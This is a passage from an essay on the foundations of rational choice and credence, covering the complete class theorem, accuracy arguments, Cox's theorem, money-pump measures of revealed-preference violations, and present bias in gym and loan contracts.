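Now suppose she gives fever A a probability of p before seeing any evidence, which statisticians call a prior. Averaged over the two fevers, the drug for A has a risk of 5 − 4p and the drug for B a risk of 1 + 4p. At least one of these is 3 or less, so the weak drug, at 4, is not best under any prior. A rule with the lowest average risk under some prior is called a Bayes rule. Wald's complete class theorem states that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule. The name comes from Wald's definition of a complete class, which *Admissibility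 is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) quotes. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule in it.

### Where the prior comes from

*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) describes a geometric argument for the theorem. We plot each rule as a point, with its risk under fever A on the horizontal axis and its risk under fever B on the vertical axis. The doctor can mix rules by tossing coins with any bias, so the available points fill the triangle with corners (1, 5), (5, 1) and (4, 4).

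Take any admissible point. A rule with a lower risk in both states would lie below it and to its left, and no available point does. So the triangle and the region below and to the left don't overlap. Neither of them has any dents, and a straight line can always separate two such shapes. The line passes through the admissible point. Because the region extends for ever downwards and to the left, the line can't slope upwards, so we can write it as

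w_A · (risk under A) + w_B · (risk under B) = constant,

where neither weight is negative and the two add up to 1. Every available point lies on the line or above it. The admissible rule therefore has the lowest weighted average risk, and the weights are the prior. For the coin toss, the line runs through (1, 5) and (5, 1), and the weights are 1/2 each.

The blood test adds the point (1.8, 1.8), and following the test is then best for any p between 0.2 and 0.8. A doctor who conditionalizes reaches the same result. If the test indicates fever B, her credence in A falls below 1/2 exactly when it started below 0.8, in which case she gives the drug for B.

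The converse, that every Bayes rule is admissible, needs a restriction. A doctor who is certain of fever A doesn't care what happens under B, so she is indifferent between the drug for A and a rule with risks (1, 6), even though the drug for A dominates that rule. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that, with finitely many states, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state positive probability.

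### Infinitely many states

The proof assumes that the set of available points includes its lower edge. If the doctor could get ever closer to risks of (1, 1) without reaching them, she could improve on every rule near that point. With infinitely many states, the usual versions also require the set of states to be compact (roughly, to include its edges and not extend forever) and the risk to vary continuously. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) reports that Lucien Le Cam later dropped several of Wald's requirements, such as a compact set of decisions.

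Without such conditions, some admissible rules aren't Bayes rules. Suppose a scientist measures a quantity once, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and her loss is the squared error of her estimate. If she reports the reading itself, her risk is 1 whatever the true value. If her prior is a normal distribution around zero with variance v, her best estimate is the reading multiplied by v/(v + 1), which has an average risk of v/(v + 1). This is always below 1, so reporting the reading isn't best under any of these priors, or under any other prior. But it is admissible, and the best rule approaches it as v grows.

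*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) lists several ways Wald and others recovered a complete class for such problems. They added rules whose average risk comes as close as we like to the minimum under suitable priors, or added limits of Bayes rules. Another approach lets priors give states infinitesimal weight.

Limits of Bayes rules can themselves be dominated, though. Suppose the scientist measures three unrelated quantities, and her loss is the sum of the three squared errors. Reporting the readings has a risk of 3. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that this rule is not admissible, and in 1961 he and Willard James gave a better one. If the readings are x, y and z, she multiplies all three by

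1 − 1/(x² + y² + z²).

Her risk is then below 3 whatever the true values are, and it is 2 if they are all zero. So someone who accepts dominance must reject a rule that most people would have thought beyond criticism.

### What the losses already contain

The essay *Complete Class*, which belongs to a discussion among people who also write about AI, recommends the theorem as a ["more purely consequentialist foundation"](*Complete Class*)

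 for decision theory. But the theorem derives only the prior. It takes the losses as given, along with the practice of averaging them.

If every result has a loss, the doctor can compare any two results. The woman with offers from a school and a research ship can't fill in such a table, because she has no single number for either job. So the theorem assumes Completeness for outcomes without arguing for it.

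Averaging is a substantial assumption too. The coin toss has a risk of 3, but its loss is always 1 or 5. On Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², the toss is worth −5 + 0.25 × 4 = −4, the same as the weak drug. Someone slightly more cautious would prefer the weak drug and wouldn't agree that the toss dominates it. A person who rejects Independence therefore has no reason to accept the table.

The theorem also has few implications for someone who makes several decisions separately. Refusing either of Elga's bets is admissible when that bet is considered alone, but refusing both is dominated. We can require one prior for both decisions only if we treat them as a single problem, and defenders of imprecise credences dispute that we should.

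The theorem also does not require the prior to be sensible. A forecaster who gives heads a credence of 0 before every toss of an ordinary coin has an admissible rule under squared error, because every other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. That rule is optimal only under a prior that gives tails probability 1.

### Credences and distance from the truth

The same reasoning applies to beliefs if we treat distance from the truth as a loss. The most common measure, the Brier score, gives a true proposition the value 1 and a false one 0, and adds up the squared differences from a person's credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Her loss is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.50 in either case.

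As in the geometrical proof of the Dutch book theorem, (0.5, 0.5) is the point nearest to hers on the line of probabilistic credences. By Pythagoras, her squared distance from either end of the line is the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that end plus 0.02, her squared distance from the line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, the accuracy argument differs from betting arguments because it relies on the purely epistemic value of her beliefs, not on what she does with them.

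De Finetti had already proved the result for squared error. In 1998 Joyce proved it for any measure that meets a list of conditions, and presented it as an argument for probabilism. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a cleaner version for credences in finitely many propositions. It covers every continuous measure that adds up a strictly proper penalty for each proposition. A penalty is strictly proper if a person expects a lower penalty from her own credence than from any other. If her credences violate the probability axioms, some credences that satisfy them have a lower total penalty in every state. If her credences satisfy the axioms, no other credences do at least as well in every state.

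The proof generalizes the one for squared error. Every such measure corresponds to a kind of distance, and the nearest probabilistic credences by that distance have a property like the one the Pythagorean theorem gives for squared error. Pruss's *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021) extended the theorem to measures that don't add up a separate penalty for each proposition. For infinitely many propositions, *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) warns against relying on results that score only some of a person's credences at a time, since the original argument was about the accuracy of all their beliefs together.

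### Which measures of accuracy?

The accuracy dominance argument depends on strict propriety, which means that a person minimises her expected penalty only by announcing her actual credence. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone with a credence of 0.6 who considers announcing 0.65. Under squared error, which is strictly proper, her expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.2425. Under the absolute difference from the truth, her expected penalty falls from 0.48 to 0.47, and she would do best to announce 1.

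The accuracy argument for probabilism fails if the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between credences and truth values. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and a person has a credence of 1/3 in each horse winning. Her penalty is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever horse wins. If she had a credence of 0 in each, her penalty would be 1. So the credences of 0, which violate the probability axioms, dominate the credences of 1/3, which satisfy them.

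We therefore need a reason to exclude this measure that doesn't already assume probabilism. Joyce offered one in 2009, and *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) summarizes it. For any probabilistic credences, a person might learn that they match the objective chances, which would make them the only rational credences for her to have. A good measure shouldn't then lead her to expect other credences to be more accurate. Hájek has objected to the argument. One weakness is that it gives only probabilistic credences this protection. A defender can answer that nothing has a 0.6 chance of happening and a 0.6 chance of not happening, but then the argument assumes that chances obey the probability axioms.

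Evidence causes another problem, which Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised in 2012. Suppose the woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 knows that the chance of rain is 0.6. If she keeps 0.6 in rain, she can only do better when it rains by lowering her credence in no rain, and only do better when it stays dry by raising it. So every pair that dominates hers conflicts with what she knows about rain. She should clearly move to 0.6 and 0.4, but this pair doesn't dominate hers, because its penalty is 0.72 in dry weather, compared with 0.52 for hers. A defender can say that being dominated is a defect even if she shouldn't adopt any of the dominating credences. This is plausible, but it complicates the simple argument that she could have been closer to the truth for certain.

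### When believing changes the facts

Dominance is a good principle only if the choice doesn't affect which state comes about, and beliefs sometimes do. Michael Caie published a case like this in 2013. A contrary friend will come to a woman's party if and only if her credence that he will come is below 0.5. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that he will come and 1 that he won't. He stays away, and her penalty is 0.25. With probabilistic credences, her penalty would be at least 0.5.

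| Credences (comes, doesn't come) | Penalty if he comes | Penalty if he doesn't | What he would do | Actual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 0.25 | Stay away | 0.25 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 1.125 | 0.125 | Come | 1.125 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stay away | 0.5 |

The credences (0.25, 0.75) are closer to the truth than (0.5, 1) in every state, as the theorem guarantees. But if she adopted them, he would come, and she would be much further from the truth.

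One response is to hold the facts fixed when we compare credences. Hilary Greaves gave a case in 2013 that makes this attractive. Someone sees a child in front of her, but giving this a credence of 0 would make many of her other beliefs perfectly accurate. Most people think it would be irrational to deny what she sees, even though she would be more accurate overall. But someone who holds the facts fixed for this reason can no longer say that rational credences are simply the ones that get a person closest to the truth. The other response is to restrict the argument to propositions that our beliefs don't influence. This covers most propositions but leaves probabilism without a general defence.

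### Accuracy and updating

Greaves and David Wallace gave the standard accuracy argument for conditionalization in 2006. Before she sees the evidence, a person should expect to be most accurate if she plans to conditionalize. The football fan's credence in a win, given that the captain is fit, is 0.6. If she learns that he is fit and adopts 0.6, her expected penalty on the proposition that her team will win is 0.24, compared with 0.25 if she moves to 0.5, as she plans.

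This argument uses her present credences to evaluate her plan, so it has no force for someone who doubts them. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, use a dominance argument instead. They add the penalty for a person's present credences to the penalty for the credences she plans to have. If she doesn't plan to conditionalize, some other combination of credences and plan has a lower total penalty in every state.

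The fan gives a credence of 0.5 to the captain being unfit, 0.3 to his being fit and a win, and 0.2 to his being fit and no win. She could instead have credences of 0.5, 0.267 and 0.233, and plan to move to 0.533 in a win if he is fit, which is what conditionalization requires. Her totals would be slightly lower whatever happened:

| | Captain unfit | Captain fit, team wins | Captain fit, team doesn't win |
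|---|---|---|---|
| Her credences and plan | 0.380 | 1.280 | 1.480 |
| The alternative | 0.376 | 1.278 | 1.478 |

Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a counterexample to one of the claims in Briggs and Pettigrew's theorem, which makes their original argument unsound, and looked for ways to repair it. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* credits both Nielsen's paper and Briggs and Pettigrew's with the current form of the result. The argument also assumed that whatever a person becomes certain of is true, but Pettigrew later generalized it to remove this assumption. Like Lewis's Dutch book, the argument is directed at a combination of credences and a plan, so it doesn't apply to someone who never made a plan.

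### Cox's derivation

The physicist Richard Cox used neither bets nor penalties. In 1946 he asked what rules any sensible measure of plausibility must follow, and argued that they are the rules of probability. He assumed that plausibility is a real number and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is, and how plausible A is given B. If we write pl(A | B) for the plausibility of A given B, then for some function F,

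pl(A and B) = F(pl(A | B), pl(B)).

Suppose the fan wonders whether the match will go ahead (C), the captain will play (B) and her team will win (A). Let x be the plausibility of A given B and C, y that of B given C, and z that of C. She can combine A and B first, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in C, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Or she can combine B and C first, which gives F(y, z), and then bring in A. Both methods are about the same three claims, so they should agree:

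F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

This is the associativity equation. If it holds for all values on the scale, and F is continuous and strictly increasing, we can turn plausibilities into numbers that multiply. We pick any plausibility u between certain falsehood and certain truth and label it 1/2. F(u, u) then gets the label 1/4, and combining this with u again gives 1/8. Associativity ensures that the grouping doesn't matter, so the labels never conflict. By continuity, some plausibility v satisfies F(v, v) = u, and it gets the label √½, or about 0.71. By repeating this we can label the whole scale, and the labels w satisfy

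w(F(x, y)) = w(x) · w(y).

For someone who measures confidence from 1 to 10, as in Zynda's argument, F(x, y) = 1 + (x − 1)(y − 1)/9 and w(x) = (x − 1)/9.

Negation determines the scale of the labels. All claims that are exactly as plausible as their negations share one label. Raising every label to some power turns this shared label into 1/2, and the labels still multiply. If the shared label is about 0.71, for example, the power is 2. Cox's remaining equations then imply that the label of "not A" is 1 minus that of A, so the labels are probabilities.

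Under Cox's assumptions, plausibilities can be rescaled into probabilities. A person's own numbers need not obey the probability axioms, so someone who rates plausibility from 1 to 10 can still meet Cox's conditions.

### Halpern's twelve points

Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that these assumptions aren't enough. His example has twelve possibilities in four groups of three. Plausibility is proportional to weight, with one exception. The weights within each group are as follows:

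| Group | Weights | First, given the first two | First two, given the group | First, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Here δ is a tiny positive number. Halpern shifts it from the first possibility in group 4 to the second whenever the whole group is under consideration. He also multiplies the weights in groups 2, 3 and 4 by huge factors so that the groups don't interfere with one another.

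Each row gives a value of F. By group 1, F(3/5, 5/11) is 3/11, and by group 3, F(3/11, 11/19) is 3/19. But by group 2, F(5/11, 11/19) is 5/19, and by group 4, F(3/5, 5/19) is (3 − δ)/19. The two final results differ, so F is not associative. Halpern proves that a smooth, increasing F nevertheless fits all the plausibilities in the example, and that no change of scale turns them into probabilities.

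Cox's two ways of combining three claims prove associativity only for values that occur together in some actual chain of three claims. The values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never form such a chain here. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern corrects his earlier statement that Cox had overlooked this. Cox had explicitly assumed associativity for all values, but Halpern doubts that we have a reason to impose it on values that never occur together.

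### Filling in the scale

In 1994 Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof of Cox's theorem by adding a density assumption, which says that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of claims has plausibilities as close to them as we like. This requires infinitely many possibilities, so his version of the theorem does not cover a roll of two dice. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents Cox's result as following from three natural assumptions, none of which is a density condition.

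Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, defends a similar requirement. He argues that a logic should apply to every subject, so we should be able to describe some situation in which three unrelated claims have almost any plausibilities we like, even if no such situation arises with the dice. Halpern accepts that this requirement repairs the proof if F is the same for all subjects, but notes that it excludes people whose confidence comes in only finitely many degrees.

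Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, assume instead that any situation could be repeated, with F combining the plausibilities of the separate runs. In Halpern's example, we can then take claims with plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 from three separate runs. These form a chain, so F has to be associative for them. This covers the dice, and with a continuity assumption it also gives countable additivity. It seems the most natural repair, though it requires a person to have views about repetitions of events that may happen only once.

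None of the repairs to Cox's theorem justifies its assumption that plausibility is a single number. Glenn Shafer argued that one number can't express ignorance. If we know nothing about life near the star Sirius and treat "life" and "no life" equally, life gets 1/2, but if we split "no life" into "planets but no life" and "no planets" and treat all three options equally, life gets 1/3. Van Horn answers that the longer list reflects additional information, that life requires planets. This explains why the numbers differ, but someone could still say that neither describes her state of mind. Van Horn also argues that a single number is the simplest option and works with expected utility.

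In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), Van Horn derives probability from four requirements that extend properties of ordinary logic. The derivation also fixes specific values. Among the cases compatible with the premises, a claim's probability is the proportion in which it is true. With no premises, "A or B" has a probability of 3/4, because it is true in three of the four combinations of truth values for A and B. Few defenders of the other arguments would want a theorem to determine specific probabilities.

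### What each argument needs

| Argument | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete class theorem | A loss for every result, averaged over chance; a closed set of options | The prior, and whether the person believes it |
| Accuracy dominance | One credence per proposition; a strictly proper measure; facts that don't depend on beliefs | Which probabilistic credences to have, and how to act on them |
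| Cox's theorem | One number per proposition; a rich enough supply of claims | The scale, the probabilities themselves, and how to act on them |

The accuracy argument and Cox's theorem both assume that a credence is a single number, so neither applies to a woman whose credence that the stranger will pull out more toothpaste ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Wald's theorem can still apply to her, since it starts from decision rules and losses rather than beliefs. But it shows only that her rule would be best under some prior. She may not have that prior, so Meacham and Weisberg's objection to representation theorems applies here too. Someone who accepts the accuracy argument or Cox's theorem still needs a theory of choice to get from credences to expected utility. None of the three gives a person with preferential gaps a reason to fill them.

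## How incoherent people are, and who profits from it

The arguments so far divide people into those who satisfy the axioms and those who don't. Probably nobody satisfies them all, so someone whose credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.01 falls in the same group as someone whose credences add up to 2. To tell them apart, we need to measure how incoherent each person is. We can then ask how much money people lose through their inconsistencies, and whether anyone else gains it.

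### Degrees of incoherent belief

Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain loses 20 cents by buying a $1 ticket on each at 60 cents. The size of that loss doesn't measure how incoherent she is, because the bookmaker could win ten times as much by selling her $10 tickets. Around 2000, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed dividing the guaranteed loss by the size of the stakes. A person's incoherence is then the highest rate of loss that a bookmaker could guarantee.

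The rate depends on what we count as the stakes. The woman loses 20 cents on tickets with a total face value of $2, which is 10%. If we instead count the most she could lose on each bet, the stakes add up to $1.20 and the rate is about 17%. Someone who sells a $1 ticket on "rain or no rain" for 90 cents also loses 10% of the face value, so by that measure he is as incoherent as she is. But the most he could lose is 10 cents, and he is certain to lose it, so his rate by the second measure is 100%.

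Dutch book and accuracy arguments support perfect coherence, which most of us can't achieve. They don't by themselves show that getting closer to it does any good. Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona argue that it does, if a person moves in the right direction. If the woman moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences, from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.55, 0.55), her sure loss falls from 20 cents to 10, and her Brier penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rains.

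Other ways of becoming less incoherent are riskier. If she changed her credences to 0.95 in rain and 0.1 in no rain, her sure loss would be only 5 cents, but her penalty would rise to about 1.71 if the day stayed dry. So "be less incoherent" is poor advice unless we also specify how to change the credences, and the best change depends on how we measure accuracy.

### Inconsistent shopping

For choices, economists start from what people buy. Suppose a shopper buys apples and loaves of bread in two different months:

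| | Cost of 1 apple and 2 loaves | Cost of 2 apples and 1 loaf | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1: apples $1, bread $2 | $5 | $4 | 1 apple and 2 loaves |
| Month 2: apples $2, bread $1 | $4 | $5 | 2 apples and 1 loaf |

In each month she pays $5 for one basket when she could have had the other for $4. If her tastes are stable and she always wants more food, the first purchase implies that she prefers the basket with more bread and the second that she prefers the one with more apples, so no utility function fits both.

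The general condition is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A purchase reveals that a person likes what she bought at least as much as anything else she could have afforded, and strictly more than anything that cost less. Under GARP, these comparisons can't form a cycle that includes a strict preference. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a person's purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits them all.

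Afriat later proposed an index of how badly a person fails this test. We ignore any alternative that would have saved her less than some share of her spending, and raise this share until no cycle remains. The index is 1 minus the share. The shopper could have saved a fifth of her spending each month, so her index is 0.8. An index of 1 means that a person is consistent, or that any share above zero, however small, is enough to remove every cycle.

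Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how much money a trader could extract from her. Suppose he starts with one apple and two loaves. In month 1 he sells them to her for $5 and buys two apples and a loaf for $4. In month 2 he sells her those for $5 and buys his original basket back for $4. He has gained $2 and still has the food he started with. The money pump index is his profit as a share of what she spent:

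[p¹·(x¹ − x²) + p²·(x² − x¹)] / [p¹·x¹ + p²·x²] = (1 + 1) / (5 + 5) = 20%.

Here p¹ and x¹ are the prices and the basket in month 1, and p¹·x¹ is the basket's cost.

The two measures agree in this case, but they can differ widely. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases, which we can illustrate with costs of 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. In each of the first two months, the shopper could have bought the next month's basket for exactly what she spent. In the third, she spent $1 when the first month's basket would have cost a penny. The money pump index adds up the waste across all three purchases, so it is 82.5%, because a trader could take 99 cents of her $1.20. Afriat's index is 1 because it depends only on the smallest waste in the cycle, which here is zero, so even the slightest tolerance for waste breaks the cycle.

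The shopper wastes the $2 even if no trader exists, since she could have had the same food for $8 by buying each basket in the other month. Echenique and colleagues call the trader a fictional character. The index therefore measures inefficiency, and a positive value is not evidence that anyone is exploiting her.

### When a pump is not a mistake

A trader can sometimes profit from someone who is behaving sensibly. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, imagine a person who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. Each month, a trader sells her the basket she wants and buys the basket she chooses in the other month. The trader loses $2 in the first month and makes $4 in the second. But the goods might be holiday food, which people want more of in December even though it costs more. Her purchases satisfy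 the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), since the larger basket would have cost $4 in the cheap month, when she spent only $2.

Lanier and colleagues therefore distinguish this kind of pump from one in which the trader never loses money in a round. Only violations of GARP allow the stricter kind. They also prove that the most a trader could extract in this way equals the least total waste, summed over the months, that any stable utility function would attribute to the shopper, so the dollar figure has a meaning even without a trader.

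The result concerns the trader's best overall strategy, whereas Echenique and colleagues average over all of a person's cycles. That average can rise, giving a worse score, even when the person becomes more consistent. Suppose the shopper with the apples and bread makes a third purchase, at month 2's prices, of 5/3 of each good. Her cycles then yield $2, $1, $2 and $1, an average of $1.50. If she had bought very slightly more bread and fewer apples the third time, the two $1 cycles would disappear and the average would rise to $2. The trader's best total is $2 in both cases.

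Using the worst single cycle instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. In another of Lanier and colleagues' examples, a trader can make $5 from the worst cycle but $8 by running two others at once.

### What 494 households bought

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to checkout records from four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest. The records cover the food purchases of 494 households from June 1991 to June 1993. The researchers grouped these purchases into 26 four-week periods. Of the 494 households, 396, or about 80%, violated GARP at least once. The average index was about 6%, which they calculate as $12.80 of the average monthly food bill of $213.

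This 6% applies only to the purchases that form a cycle. For cycles of two purchases, the median household had two violations out of 325 pairs of periods. At average spending, a trader who exploited both would make about $50, or 1% of two years' food bills. This estimate is rough, and the two violations may overlap. Larger losses are rare.

Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households had higher scores. Changing tastes don't seem to explain the violations. If seasonal tastes, such as liking ice cream more in summer, caused them, scores should be higher when comparing summer with winter than when comparing winter with spring. But the average was 1.5% for summer and winter, and 2.2% for winter and spring.

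Some violations may not be real. The records give shelf prices, but about 14% of transactions were at other prices, mostly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of this size could produce the observed scores in perfectly consistent households. At the 5% significance level, they could not rule this out for any of the violations. Their test is biased towards this result, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistency in only about 5% of cases.

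This is weaker support for rationality than it sounds. In the same study's simulations, 494 households divided their budgets among the goods at random, and on average only three or four violated GARP. Random spending spread over hundreds of products probably averages out to what looks like a stable taste for a bit of everything. So a household can pass the test without maximizing anything, and the real households failed it about a hundred times as often as the random ones.

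The original study checked only cycles of up to four purchases, because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. In a comment, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing the exact average is impractical for large datasets. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the average by sampling. The method puts the periods in a random order, evaluates the cycles that this order generates, and repeats, giving less weight to cycles that come up more often. On the same data, the average over cycles of all lengths is 6.07%, compared with 6.10% for the short ones. The households' inconsistencies therefore show up almost entirely in short cycles.

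### Close to expected utility?

GARP tests whether some utility function fits a person's choices, not whether she maximizes expected utility. Suppose two states are equally likely. A ticket that pays $1 in the first costs 55 cents, and one that pays $1 in the second costs 50 cents. Someone buys ten of the first and eight of the second. A single choice can't form a cycle, so her Afriat index is 1. But no risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility would buy more of the 55-cent ticket when both are equally likely to pay.

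Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito (2023) measure such failures by the smallest error that would explain them. Her choices here would be explained if she misjudged the ratio of the prices by 10%, or believed that the first state was 10% more likely than the second. If no error is needed, her choices fit expected utility exactly. In three large experiments, they found many people whose choices fit some utility function but not expected utility.

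*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) compares the two standards using data from an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014) that resembles Ellsberg's urn experiment. Each of 154 subjects divided a budget among three securities 50 times, at varying prices. Each security paid off in one of three states. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two.

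Only 20 subjects (13%) satisfied GARP, and none fitted expected utility perfectly. Most came fairly close to GARP, with a median Afriat index of about 0.96. Dembo and colleagues calculate a similar index for expected utility, and only 29% of subjects scored above 0.9 on it. Allowing for caution about unknown probabilities raised that share to at most 68%.

One subject nearly always bought equal amounts of the two securities with unknown probabilities, so it didn't matter which of those states occurred. This subject's index was 0.94 for GARP but 0.66 for expected utility. A utility function that gives extra weight to the worse of the two uncertain payoffs scored 0.85. In this case, then, most of what looks like waste under expected utility is a consistent dislike of unknown odds.

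Every subject who violated GARP had at least one cycle of two purchases. Dembo and colleagues count these cycles as failures of Completeness, because someone who maximizes a complete preference within her budget never produces one. Twenty-five of the violators (16% of the whole sample) also had longer cycles that contained no two-purchase cycle, which points to failures of Transitivity.

What they call "incompleteness" is easy to confuse with preferential gaps. The woman with the two job offers might choose erratically and produce a cycle of two purchases, but so might someone with complete preferences who changes her mind or clicks on the wrong point of the screen. We can't distinguish these cases from choices alone, so these results don't show how common preferential gaps are.

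Unknown probabilities are not the main source of inconsistency either. In a parallel experiment, 168 subjects knew that all three states were equally likely, and their scores for GARP and expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those of the other group.

### Learning from a loss

Whether people stay inconsistent may depend on whether anyone exploits the inconsistency to take their money. Preference reversal is a well-known test case. Offered a choice between a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, many people choose the safer bet. But when asked to price each bet, they put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

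Suppose someone prices the long shot at $12 and the safer bet at $8, but prefers the safer bet when choosing between them. A trader can sell her the long shot for $12, let her swap it for the safer bet, and then buy that back for $8. She has lost $4 and holds neither bet. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu published an experiment that exploited subjects this way. After a few rounds of trading, the preference reversals largely disappeared.

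This supports the idea that exploitation corrects people, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The subjects lost money immediately, in the same way each time, and could see which of their answers had caused the loss. A shopper who loses $2 by buying apples in the wrong month is never shown the loss.

### Present bias

Inconsistency over time gives businesses a better opportunity. Someone may prefer the larger and later of two rewards while both are far away, then switch to the smaller one when it is due. The standard model is the beta-delta model, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. At each moment, a person values her present and future utilities as

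u₀ + β·(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The factor δ discounts each further period by the same proportion. Her preferences are consistent over time if β is 1, but if β is below 1, she gives extra weight to whichever period is the present, so her preferences change as time passes.

Suppose β is 0.7, δ is 1, a period is a day, and her utility is the number of dollars she receives. She can have $100 on day 30 or $120 on day 31. On day 0 these are worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 and 0.7 × 120 = 84 to her, so she prefers the $120. On day 30 the $100 is worth 100, because it is due that day, and the $120 is still worth 84, so she takes the $100.

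A trader can profit from the switch. Suppose she has a claim to $100 on day 30. On day 0 he offers to exchange it for $120 on day 31, for a fee of $5. She agrees, since the exchange is worth $14 to her. On day 30 he offers her $90 for her claim to the $120, and she accepts because the claim is worth only $84 to her that day. She gets $90 on the day she would have received $100, and she has also paid the $5 fee. The trader keeps $15 and never has to pay the $120.

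This works if she is naive, meaning she expects her later self to share her present preferences. A sophisticated person knows she will sell for $90 on day 30, so on day 0 she values the exchange at 0.7 × 90 − 5 = 58. She refuses because this is less than the 70 she already has.

But sophistication doesn't fully protect her. Suppose she already holds the claim to $120, and the trader says he will offer her $90 for it on day 30. Today the claim is worth $84 to her if she will keep it and $63 if she will sell it then, so she will pay him up to $21 not to make the offer. As in the pumps against people who violate Independence, he takes her money because she looks ahead. She needs a way to bind herself, such as an account that locks the money until day 31, and if she has to pay for it, she still loses money because of what she would choose on day 30.

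### Gyms and loans

Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied real contracts in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), using the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 per expected visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. On average they missed out on $600 in savings over their membership.

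A sophisticated person might have chosen the flat fee deliberately, so that each visit is free and she has less of an excuse to stay at home. The cancellation data are harder to explain this way. Monthly members paid more than annual members for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay enrolled for more than a year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the leading explanations are that people overestimate their future self-control or their future efficiency, including how promptly they will cancel.

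Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi (2010) analyzed a similar problem in credit markets. A loan can have cheap terms for people who repay on time and large penalties for those who delay, as many credit cards do. Suppose a borrower with a β of 0.7 must repay $100 next month, or can pay $40 then and $80 a month later. When she signs, all the payments are in the future, so she values the two options at costs of 70 and 84 and plans to pay the $100. When the bill arrives, she values paying in full at a cost of 100 and delaying at 40 + 0.7 × 80 = 96, so she delays and pays $20 more in total.

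She only has to be slightly naive for this to work. If she believed her β would be 0.76, she would expect delaying to cost her 100.8 and would still plan to pay on time. A lender can design the terms so that a small mistake about her self-control is expensive. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, lenders compete, and the penalties help pay for the attractive basic terms. Borrowers who misjudge themselves borrow too much because the loan looks cheap, and they suffer large welfare losses. A legal ban on large penalties for delaying small repayments might make them better off.

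### Can competition protect people?

Laibson and Leeat Yariv reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Safety in Markets* (2007). In their model, consumers can have a wide range of preferences that change over time, and any beliefs about their own future behavior. They prove that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with less than she started with, although a monopolist could exploit the same people.

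The trader with the $120 claim profits because he is the only one bidding on day 30. If he had rivals and interest rates were close to zero, they would bid the price of a claim to $120 tomorrow up to nearly $120. She would sell at that price and be better off than if she had kept her $100. The trader gave her the claim for $100 and a $5 fee, so he would lose about $15 and would not have offered the exchange.

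The theorem rules out Dutch books but not bad decisions. The borrower who delays pays $120 instead of $100, but she gets something for the extra $20, which is another month to pay $60 of the total. She could avoid the penalty if another lender offered her the $60 at an ordinary rate when the bill arrived. Competition to sign her up for the original loan doesn't help her avoid it, because that competition happens before she is tempted to delay.

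## Long-run wealth, market selection and ergodicity economics

A person can fall behind without anyone exploiting her, because other people's wealth grows faster. Suppose someone starts with $100 and repeatedly bets all her money on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to her wealth and tails removes 40%.

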